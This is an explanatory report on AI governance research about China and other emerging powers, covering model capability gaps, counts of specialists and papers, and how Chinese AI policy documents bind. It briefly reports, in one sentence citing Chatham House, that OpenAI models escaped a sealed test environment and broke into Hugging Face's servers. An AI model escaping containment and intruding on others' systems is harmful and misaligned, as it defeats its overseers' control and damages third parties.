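# How AI Governance Research Covers China and Other Emerging Powers, and the Expertise It Requires

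## Who studies AI governance outside the West, and why it matters

AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the research on them. People in the United States and Europe write most of that research, mostly in English, but many of their conclusions depend on what other countries do. Anyone proposing that companies hold back a dangerous system has to consider whether Chinese companies would hold back too, and anyone planning to track the world's large data centres has to account for the Gulf monarchies that are paying for some of them. A small group of specialists studies how China, India, Saudi Arabia and other states outside the West develop AI and make rules for it.

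### Basic terms

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from misuse, as when a criminal gets a model to write an attack on a hospital's computers, or from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Some of this work is engineering, which overlaps with governance wherever a rule depends on a test of what a model can do.

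Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. Definitions vary on borderline cases. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by mostly Chinese institutions for a Beijing organisation, also includes models that lead in one specialised field, and software agents and robots that run on frontier models. It sets no threshold of size or computing power.

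A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access. The difference matters to regulators because publication can't be undone. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model.

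Country expertise means knowing a country's language, institutions, policy process and people well enough to judge evidence first-hand. Judging evidence is the demanding part. In August 2026, the London think tank Chatham House relayed a Financial Times report in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*. According to the report, Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. To judge that report rather than just repeat it, a researcher has to know which agency could impose such a limit, what the companies would stand to lose, and whom to ask.

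### Which countries count as emerging powers

There is no agreed list of emerging powers, so writers choose countries to suit their question. *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address large global problems, starts from influence over technology and puts China first by a wide margin. It places India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Brazil lower, for different reasons. Russia has a weaker technology industry and a much smaller economy than China. India and Brazil seem less likely to lead in new technologies, and India's many English speakers already do some of the bridging between countries that a specialist would do. The two Gulf states have capital and energy but no AI models that compete with China's.

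In *Emerging Powers and the Future of American Statecraft*, Christopher Chivvis and Beatrix Geaghan-Breiner (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, asked how the United States should deal with countries it had neglected while it worried about China and Russia. They chose ten: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye. They based the choice mainly on the present and future size of economies and populations, but also gave some weight to diplomatic ambition, strategic importance and geographic spread. The ten countries hold about a third of the world's people and produce a fifth of its output.

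Only Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia appear on both lists. Carnegie's omits China and Russia. It also omits the Emirates, probably because it selects by size and the Emirates are a small country whose importance to AI comes from money and electricity. Related terms group countries differently. "Middle powers" usually includes Germany and South Korea, as Chivvis and Geaghan-Breiner note, while "rising powers" would include China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies a version of "middle powers" to AI alone. "Global South" and "Global Majority" are broader and cover most of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Here "emerging powers" means every country on either list, including China and Russia.

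### China's models and the Gulf's resources

China most deserves researchers' attention because its companies build models close to the frontier and publish the weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and then released its full weights, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that the model ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. A successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

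In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the date its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3, the second figure had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date. China's best open model was therefore about three months behind the best closed models and about three months ahead of its nearest American open rival. American companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in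 which case China is further behind than these figures show.

Other measures show larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models of all kinds trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, it put the best open-weight models from any country four months behind the best closed models. The gap also depends on the task. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability soon after its launch, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A model that looked three months behind on a general index was much weaker at the skill that worried governments most.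 Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is better at hacking, but closed models have improved too. When UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June 2026. The institute had estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on such tasks, and it judged that this gap had broadly held.

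Forecasts of the gap between American and Chinese AI models differ. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could widen to nine months because of American export controls on chips, immature Chinese substitutes and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's output. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, emphasizes instead that China has dozens of strong developers that take turns in the lead, while the United States has three leading ones. Having many strong developers protects a country if one company fails, but it helps less against a chip shortage, which would affect all of them.

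Because the lag is a few months, people all over the world will probably be able to do next year, on their own machines, whatever a closed American model can do today, and they will be able to remove the safeguards. Many already use Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed or nearly passed a billion downloads, according to a count cited by Chatham House. Rules that bind only American developers don't cover Chinese models. Beijing has also begun to pair its technology with diplomacy, including a new intergovernmental body, WAICO.

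In the Gulf, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates matter because they have plenty of money and energy, and large data centres need enormous amounts of both. 80,000 Hours therefore expects them to influence AI, though it says their exact role is unclear.

### The people who do the research

Foreign-policy think tanks produce much of the English-language work. They include Chatham House in London and, in Washington, Carnegie, the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their main advantage is a level of access to officials and regional experts that few university departments could arrange. For the Carnegie study, Chivvis and Geaghan-Breiner compared votes in the UN General Assembly with trade and investment figures, interviewed senior diplomats from the ten countries off the record,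 and held private roundtables with White House officials. Regional experts reviewed or co-wrote the case studies of individual countries that Carnegie published alongside it.

However, such institutions tend to start from what their own government should do. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, CSIS, 2026), for example, treats cheap Chinese models as a threat to the American bet on frontier models. That is a fair concern for Washington, but it draws attention away from other questions, such as which precautions Chinese developers take. Another think-tank paper, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), makes a similar complaint, arguing that Washington and Beijing quarrel over who may have AI and neglect what the models do. It cites an incident that a ban on Chinese models would not have prevented. In the week Kimi K3 launched, OpenAI models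 reportedly escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

Research groups that focus on severe AI risks have roughly the opposite profile. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy closely follow the capabilities of new models and study unprecedented catastrophes, but they often have too few people who know China. 80,000 Hours, which recruits for such organisations, reports that they struggle to find staff who understand both the country and the risks, as well as people with Chinese contacts. Joint work fills some of these gaps. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) includes contributions from researchers at both groups, the founding director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar of cyberspace governance.

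University scholars of law, politics and area studies (the study of a region through its language, history and institutions) are better at explaining why a government behaves as it does. Zhang's legal study, for example, traces the character of China's AI rules to the state's conflicting roles as the AI industry's policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises this literature and finds that its concerns differ from those behind frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to precautions before a model becomes dangerous. Academic publishing also struggles to keep up with AI development. Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to its successor in about three months, less time than many journals need to review an article.

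Translators and newsletter writers cover developments as they happen. Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI, the best-known example, translates Chinese essays, reports and company documents into English for people who could not otherwise read them. These readers depend on the translator's choice of texts. A translated essay shows that someone in China holds a view, but readers need further knowledge to tell whether the author influences a ministry or only reaches a few hundred subscribers.

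Researchers inside these countries are best placed to observe AI governance there, and some help make the policy they study. Xue Lan, who has proposed a scheme for matching types of AI risk to regulatory tools, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The World Internet Conference report drew on Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Baidu and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, and one of its three leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher. It ranks crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers, and treats catastrophic risks as poorly understood but worth assessing in advance. It excludes military AI, and it assesses the readiness of 24 countries but warns against reading the result as a ranking. Closeness to power may encourage such tact, though insiders can be blunt. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation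 that works on AI safety, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

### How the specialism grew

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and few people in the West who worried about advanced AI could read it. Ding, then at Oxford University, began his translations soon afterwards. The first 80,000 Hours guide to the subject dates from about 2018, with later edits. In *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, 80,000 Hours knew of "several people" on this path and wanted ten to 20. It based its advice on a few weeks of work by one commissioned researcher. It warned against campaigning in China, where a bad first impression would be hard to undo, and recommended a small number of strong ties with Chinese experts. CSET opened in 2019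 and set up its own translation programme, and Concordia AI began to connect Chinese and foreign safety researchers. GovAI grew from an Oxford research group into an independent centre, and institutes appeared in Beijing that Western groups could write papers with. The number of specialists has grown more slowly. In its 2026 text, 80,000 Hours still knows only a few people who have seriously tried to acquire the skill.

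## How much of the research covers China and other emerging powers

80,000 Hours finds country specialists scarce, but that impression is hard to check, partly because people who complain that AI governance research neglects China can mean different things. They may be talking about research on China, research produced there, or the attention that people abroad pay to research from China when they read it, cite it or report on it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), for example, is research on China. It describes the rise of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. Most of the research from China that anyone has counted concerns AI models, and a Tsinghua University paper on getting past a chatbot's safeguards may not mention Chinese policy at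 all.

These quantities can change independently. Chinese laboratories could double their output of safety papers without anyone in Washington learning more about how Chinese regulators approve a chatbot, and a foreign analyst can write well about those regulators without reading technical papers. The evidence is also uneven. Several groups have counted papers from China, often alongside papers from India and Europe, but the best-known count of people who work on China is five years old, and the evidence on foreign attention is mostly citation figures and anecdotes.

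### Fewer than 100 people

In *China-related AI safety and governance*, 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people work full-time on AI governance worldwide, and that fewer than 10% of them, or fewer than 100 people, are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. According to a footnote, the 10% is based on a count 80,000 Hours made in October 2021 at GovAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies set up. Of their 60 staff members, affiliates and research fellows, three worked on China-related topics.

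Three out of 60 is 5%, but the count is so small that two more specialists on the staff lists would have raised the estimate to more than 8%. If the 60 were a random draw from the whole field, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of China specialists would run from about 1% to about 14%, or from 10 to 140 people in a field of 1,000. With a true share of 14%, only about one draw in 40 would contain three or fewer specialists, and with a true share of 1%, about one in 40 would contain three or more.

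The 60 weren't chosen at random, and the interval doesn't account for that. The sample leaves out CSET, Carnegie and every Chinese institution, although the same guide lists eight Chinese think tanks and university centres that work on AI. Adding them would raise the share, while adding groups that work only on American or European law would lower it. The footnote also doesn't quite match the claim it supports. 80,000 Hours uses the three people to estimate how many people work on coordination, but they worked on "China-related topics", which could include chip exports or surveillance. Affiliates may also be part-time, whereas the headline figure is for full-time workers.

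The other problem is that the guess of "fewer than 100" dates from October 2021. 80,000 Hours has since updated the guide, which now mentions a Chinese visa programme launched in October 2025 and lists think tanks as of 2026, but it hasn't updated the count. A newer headcount doesn't seem to exist. A tally of vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board that call for Chinese-language skills would be a decent substitute, but the guide doesn't include one. Funding is also hard to trace, at least on the Chinese side. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that broad donation figures don't show how much reaches independent researchers.

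A headcount is only a rough guide to what people write about. Measuring how much governance research is about China would require sampling papers and recording which countries each one analyses, and none of the counts described below does that.

Still, more material about China is available in English than in 2021. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published its first survey of Chinese AI safety in October 2023. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other guests at the British government's AI Safety Summit, and the organisation briefed more than a dozen institutions on it, including Brookings, CSIS and Google DeepMind. A second edition followed in May 2024, and Kwan Yee Ng's talk *AI Policy in China* drew on it. The latest edition appeared in July 2026 with an interactive website. Concordia AI also published four regular briefs in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*,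 between September 10 and October 29, 2026.

The China AI Bulletin, another newsletter, covers similar topics every two weeks. Its founders started it because they thought people discussing international coordination often had an incomplete or outdated picture of China. Volunteers have compiled a long reading list, the *China x AI reference list August 2025 update* (2025), which grew out of a six-week discussion group. Much of this work depends on a few people. Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all four of Concordia's autumn briefs, and the 2026 survey has four authors.

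### Safety papers from China

The longest data series on papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data project. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 30% had an author at an American organisation, 18% had one at a European organisation, and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. Tsinghua ranked fifth by number of articles, and every other institution in the top ten was American.

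In two earlier ETO analyses, both covering 2017 to 2022, China's share of AI safety research was about half its share of all AI research, while the American share of safety research was more than twice the American share of all AI research. *The state of global AI research* reports that Chinese authors appeared on 25% of all AI articles and American authors on 18%. For safety articles alone, *The state of global AI safety research* puts China at 12% and the United States at 40%.

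ETO covered only articles with English titles or abstracts, so it left out work published solely in Chinese. That filter lowers China's share in both analyses, so it can explain the difference between them only if Chinese researchers publish safety work in Chinese more often than they do other AI work. They might do so on topics close to law and policy, but that seems less likely for the technical papers that make up most of the data. Chinese researchers probably did put less of their effort into safety in those years.

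Changes between editions deserve less weight. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% between ETO's two safety analyses, though the periods they cover overlap by five years. By rough arithmetic, the fall could be real only if Americans appeared on just one in seven or so of the articles from 2023. ETO's updated data or methods more likely brought in more articles from elsewhere. ETO used a machine-learning model to identify safety articles under a deliberately broad definition, warned of false positives, and called its numbers estimates. Its clusters of safety research include gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data).

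Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines its subject much more narrowly. It covers papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially, but only those about frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models or models for scientific research. It excludes safety work on smaller models, as well as data security, the protection of model weights and military AI. It reports an average of six papers a month over seven months of 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six months.

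The two definitions produce very different totals. In ETO's data, 12 per cent of 45,000 articles have at least one author at a Chinese organisation, which is 5,400 over six years, or 75 a month. Concordia counted six a month for part of 2023, a period ETO's data also cover. Both figures can be right because ETO counts papers that Concordia excludes, such as one on gender bias in a small image classifier. Concordia would also exclude a paper by nine Americans and one researcher in Shanghai, unless it judged the Shanghai researcher's contribution substantial.

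Concordia's monthly count rose to about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, gives 50 to 60 a month for mid-2026 in *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode recorded after a trip in July 2026. Both figures come from Concordia, so neither independently confirms the other. Labenz describes the growth as more than tenfold, starting from a couple of papers a month in 2023. Measured from the early 2024 average of nearly 15, it is a little less than fourfold. The increase came after ETO's data end.

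The comparison with American output is much less certain. Labenz asked AI chatbots, including Claude, for a rough figure, and their answers ranged from 50 to a few hundred papers a month for the United States or the English-speaking world. He concluded that American output is a multiple of China's, but less than ten times as large. This is a reasonable guess, not a measurement, because nobody applied Concordia's inclusion rules to American papers. If ETO's old ratio of two and a half American articles to each Chinese one still held for frontier work, 57 Chinese papers would correspond to about 140 American ones, which is within Labenz's range.

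Concordia also looked at who leads the work. It took the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear, and listed every group that had at least one such person on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified in 2024, down from 13 in the first edition because Concordia had tightened its criteria. Most were in universities, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. Labenz found the same pattern in 2026 and thinks China has nothing like the American network of independent safety nonprofits. If so, a researcher who looks for the field in nonprofit staff lists will miss most of it.

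Which research counts as "from China" is not always clear. Concordia's 11 groups include the Asian research laboratory of Microsoft, an American company. They also include a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but Concordia left that team off its chart of the groups' locations because researchers in the United States had done the work.

### Why other counts disagree

In studies of related subjects, China ranges from far behind the United States to almost level with it. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 692 papers on AI bias, nearly all published since 2015. It counted 1,145 authors in the United States, on 389 papers; 241 in China, on 60; 183 in the United Kingdom, on 79; and 64 in India, on 25. The first author, who usually does most of the work, was American on 48.7% of the papers.

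The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the field is. It is 0 when every country has the same number of first-authored papers and 1 when a single country has them all. Across the 52 countries that had contributed any, it was 0.78.

In *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found almost as many papers from China as from the United States. They searched the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, in October 2024 and assigned each paper to the country of its corresponding author, the one listed as its contact. Of 510 papers, 84 came from the United States, 76 from China, 40 from England and 12 from India.

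| Study | Subject | American papers | Chinese papers | Chinese papers per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2017–2022 | All AI research | 18% | 25% | about 140 |
| Kim and colleagues, to October 2024 | AI systems that the EU AI Act restricts | 16% | 15% | 90 |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | AI safety, broadly defined | 30% | 12% | 40 |
| Shrestha and colleagues, 2015–2026 | AI bias | 56% | 9% | 15 |

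Differences in how the studies assigned papers to countries explain little of the spread. Kim's team credited each paper to one country, while Shrestha's team, for the figures in the table, credited each paper to every author's country. But when Shrestha's team counted only first authors, they found 337 American papers and 51 Chinese ones, again 15 Chinese papers per 100 American.

The choice of subject explains much more. Kim's team wanted research on the kinds of AI system that the European Union's AI Act bans or treats as high-risk, including those used in education, so it searched for papers that mentioned AI, "regulation" or "governance", and a term such as "education". Education supplied 186 of the papers, more than any other category, and is the only category in which China had more papers than America, with 35 to 32. In the remaining categories, America's lead widens to 61 entries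 against China's 45, counting a paper once for each category it falls into.

Some of those education papers may have little to do with governance. "Self-regulated learning" and "self-regulation" are among the most frequent author keywords, with eight uses each. The first is a term from educational psychology for pupils planning and monitoring their own study, and a search for "regulation" would pick up papers that use the second. Kim's team screened titles and abstracts for relevance but evidently kept a number of these papers. The near-tie they found between the two countries is therefore poor evidence that China produces as much research as the United States on governing AI in the sense used here.

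Bias research shows the opposite pattern. In general work on defining and reducing unfairness, the largest part of Shrestha's collection, 58.3% of papers had American first authors and 1.3% had Chinese first authors. In work on language models, the Chinese share was 17.2%. Chinese researchers were therefore well represented in the study of a widely used technology but almost absent from the study of fairness as a concept. An outsider who searched only for "bias" would conclude that China hardly takes part in research on AI's social effects, even though a search for "large language models" would show it to be the second-largest contributor in the world.

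Language also distorts the counts, probably more for governance than for technical safety. Chinese machine-learning researchers publish in English because the leading conferences require it, while Chinese legal scholars and policy specialists write largely for Chinese journals and officials. Neither Kim's team nor Shrestha's searched CNKI, the main database of Chinese journal articles. Shrestha's team admit that they can't tell whether few papers exist or few are indexed, though they think broader coverage would be unlikely to reverse the imbalance. They're probably right about research on bias, where American papers outnumber Chinese ones by more than six to one. Whether the same is true of law and policy won't be known until someone counts the articles in Chinese journals.

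These databases also omit most think-tank reports, including the Carnegie and CSET work that officials are most likely to read. Therefore, none of the four counts in the table measures what people in the field would consider governance research.

Some studies exclude Chinese institutions when they choose their sample. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, analysed 1,178 safety and reliability papers and concluded that a handful of technology companies dominate AI governance research. The papers came from five Western companies and six American universities, so a Chinese paper could be included only if it had a co-author at one of them. Their comparison of companies with universities doesn't depend on Chinese data and may well hold. But the sample can't show who dominates the field worldwide, because it leaves out Tsinghua, which published more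 safety articles than at least three of the six universities, judging by ETO's ranking.

Emerging powers other than China account for few papers under every definition. India has 25 of the 692 bias papers and 12 of Kim's 510, where it ranks below the Netherlands. When Kim's team listed the leading countries for each type of AI system, South Africa accounted for seven entries and Russia for five. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates didn't appear in any of the lists, though they may have published single papers, too few to be included. ETO's summaries give no figures for these countries. With counts this low, a couple of prolific researchers could double a country's share.

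Research about these countries is even harder to measure. One weak hint is that the only law among the frequent keywords in Kim's data is the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation. Kim's team built their search around another European law, which skews the result, but the papers came from all over the world.

### Who reads whom

Safety research from China is cited often. Chinese organisations had authors on 12% of the safety articles in ETO's 2018–2023 data and on 18% of the most-cited tenth. About 15% of the articles with a Chinese-affiliated author therefore reached the top tenth, the same share as for American articles, compared with about 9% for European ones. These figures don't isolate foreign interest, because they include citations from inside China and count joint Chinese and American articles for both countries.

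Among papers on bias, China and India had the lowest median citations of the ten most productive countries. This is compatible with the more favorable finding above, since a country can produce a few widely cited papers while its typical paper is rarely cited. Bias is also the subject in which Chinese researchers contributed least to the general theory that other researchers cite most.

Some Chinese AI safety work gets little or no news coverage. In July 2026, a couple of days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI in Beijing. One of the hub's five board members is a European professor who is moving to China to help run it. Speakers said they hoped to match two Western centres, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, and would send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. The slides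 showed the logos of METR, Apollo Research and other Western groups whose work had inspired the research presented. Labenz later looked for English-language coverage of the launch and found none. When the staff of Cognitive Revolution searched in English and Chinese, they found only Tsinghua's own announcement, in Chinese.

On the same trip, Labenz learned that a large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads the American debate on AI safety and files a daily report. He concludes that the Chinese understand Americans better than Americans understand them.

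Labenz may be right, but his evidence is one event and one company, which he can't name because he promised its staff anonymity. Universities often open research centres without foreign press coverage, and Labenz doesn't say how many Chinese outlets covered the opening of LISA. An automated digest also costs very little, so producing one doesn't show that anybody at the company reads it. American companies may well run similar agents on Chinese sources without having told him.

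Other small pieces of evidence mostly point the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, came out on February 3. Within three weeks, two research assistants at a Fudan University centre had published a summary, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026). A 2025 paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory cites Guaranteed Safe AI, a Western research programme, in its opening paragraph. According to 80,000 Hours, Jeffrey Ding has observed that translators quickly translate Western coverage of AI into Chinese, but that the reverse doesn't happen.

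American groups do sometimes pay attention to work from Chinese companies. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put a ByteDance paper on unlearning, or making a model forget dangerous knowledge, on its list of the best safety papers of 2023. But Concordia traced the ByteDance team's safety work to researchers in the United States, so the listing is a weak example of Americans noticing research done in Beijing.

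More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Kenya, nominated representatives to a panel that advised on the 2026 report. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the report. Carnegie credits two of its fellows, Scott Singer and Jane Munga (2026), as authors. Munga works in its Africa programme, and Singer wrote the CnAISDA study with two co-authors.

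The panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy. A seat on it lets a nominee challenge a passage before publication, which few researchers in Lagos or Jakarta could otherwise do. However, having a seat does not show how much research a country produces or how widely others read that research. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, both made nominations, but neither appears in any of Kim's lists of leading countries.

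## How Chinese AI policy is made and how to read its documents

Even with a good translation of a Chinese policy document, a reader still has to work out how much the document matters. On September 14, 2026, a standards committee called TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of voluntary recommendations. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited it to "the Chinese government". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, credited the previous version to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in AGORA, ETO's database of AI laws and policies, lists the first version as "enacted".

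These descriptions have some basis, because the CAC guided the drafting and TC260 belongs to the state. But someone who read only these three could easily conclude that China had passed a law on AI safety. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), China still had no national AI law in November 2026.

### Who can do what

The Communist Party sets the direction, and state agencies turn it into rules. The seven-member Politburo Standing Committee is at the top. One member, Ding Xuexiang, also heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reported that at Davos in early 2025 he called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect.

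The wider Politburo holds study sessions, at which an expert lectures to the leaders and Xi Jinping then speaks. It held sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. Study sessions don't create rules, but lower-level officials borrow their wording. In April 2025 Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Five months later TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, and its 2026 framework repeats all three phrases in one sentence. An analyst who knows where such a phrase came from can tell whether officials are proposing something new or repeating the leadership's wording.

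The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank just below laws, and plans that direct ministries and provinces. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes the use of AI across the economy, society and government (Linklaters, *China dual track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development*, 2025).

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, meets in full once a year, so its Standing Committee passes most laws. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee adopted several laws, ratified the agreement that set up WAICO (the intergovernmental AI body in Shanghai), and removed the minister of industry and information technology, all at one closing meeting on November 6, 2026. Bills that reach a vote almost always pass, so researchers learn more from which bills get onto the agenda than from the votes.

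AI companies deal most often with the CAC, which writes regulations, runs the filing system for chatbots and leads enforcement campaigns. It is also a Party body, since the same staff serve as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Lists of drafters can use either name, so a reader who didn't know about both would count one organisation as two. For example, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to using AI securely, credits a data and technology support centre under the Party name, while Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice of the new framework's release, credits the same centre under the state name.

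Several ministries share the rest of the work:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both promotes the AI industry and regulates it. In April 2026 it and nine other institutions issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees.
- The science ministry funds research and has long had a hand in research ethics.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and co-signs some CAC rules, including those on labelling AI-generated content.
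- The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and oversees the National Data Administration. In July 2026 it led an action plan on international AI cooperation.
- The foreign ministry represents China on AI at the United Nations and led the Chinese side in a first dialogue with Britain in May 2025.

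The bodies below the ministries write, test and advise but cannot punish anyone. One of them, the committee TC260, drafts most of the technical standards on AI security. It formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), whose initials are on the framework's cover, but the CAC steers its work on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places it under the CAC, while AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) places it under the SAC. Companies help write its texts. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and two large state banks, for example, helped draft the January 2026 guide. Concordia AI, one of the main English-language sources on TC260, has also joined its working group on AI safety.

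CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, publishes reports, tests models and serves as secretariat of an industry alliance. It also plans to write supporting standards for the ethics rules and has said it would explore setting up a centre to review projects under those rules. When CAICT recommends more testing, readers should remember that it might carry out the tests.

State-backed laboratories, mainly the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, evaluate models and publish research. University experts advise the government, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who counsels the State Council. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach the leadership. CnAISDA brings many of these institutions together, mostly to represent China abroad.

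### Which documents bind anyone

The table below ranks the main kinds of document by legal force. Their order by political weight is different. For example, a speech by Xi, at the bottom of the table, can matter more than a standard in the middle.

| Document | Who must comply | What foreign readers often get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Everyone within its scope | They assume every clause creates a duty |
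| Departmental regulation | Companies and others within its scope | They treat a draft as final, or "interim" as weak |
| Mandatory standard (code GB) | Anyone offering the product or service it covers | They take it for technical advice |
| Recommended standard (code GB/T) | Nobody, unless a rule, contract or regulator relies on it | They dismiss it as voluntary |
| Framework | Nobody | They call it a law or a regulation |
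| Action plan | Ministries and local governments, as a political task | They read its goals as rules for companies |
| Think-tank report | Nobody | They take it for the ministry's position |
| Scholars' draft law | Nobody | They take it for a government bill |
| Leader's speech | Nobody in law, but officials must respond | They dismiss it as talk, or report it as a policy already in force |

Even a law may contain clauses with no practical effect. When legislators revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, they added an article on AI, but AI Safety in China judged that it created no new binding obligations for developers. The article was a signal to officials that AI mattered to cybersecurity. Companies' duties come mostly from departmental regulations. *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's summary of the law as of February 2026, lists CAC provisions on recommendation algorithms and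 on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar generated media, alongside the general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Many of these regulations have "interim" in their titles but still bind companies, as the interim measures on generative AI have since August 2023.

It is harder to tell how binding a standard is, because a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice. If the CAC judges chatbots against a recommended standard, a company that ignores it won't get its chatbot approved. Other standards are formally mandatory. For example, a regulation requires companies to label AI-generated content, and a mandatory standard that took effect on the same day specifies how.

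English reports can blur these grades through their choice of verb. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which Reuters wrote "require" developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by agents. Agencies usually use such guidelines to tell local officials and companies what they want, without attaching a penalty. An analyst would check the Chinese text for a chapter on legal liability before repeating "require".

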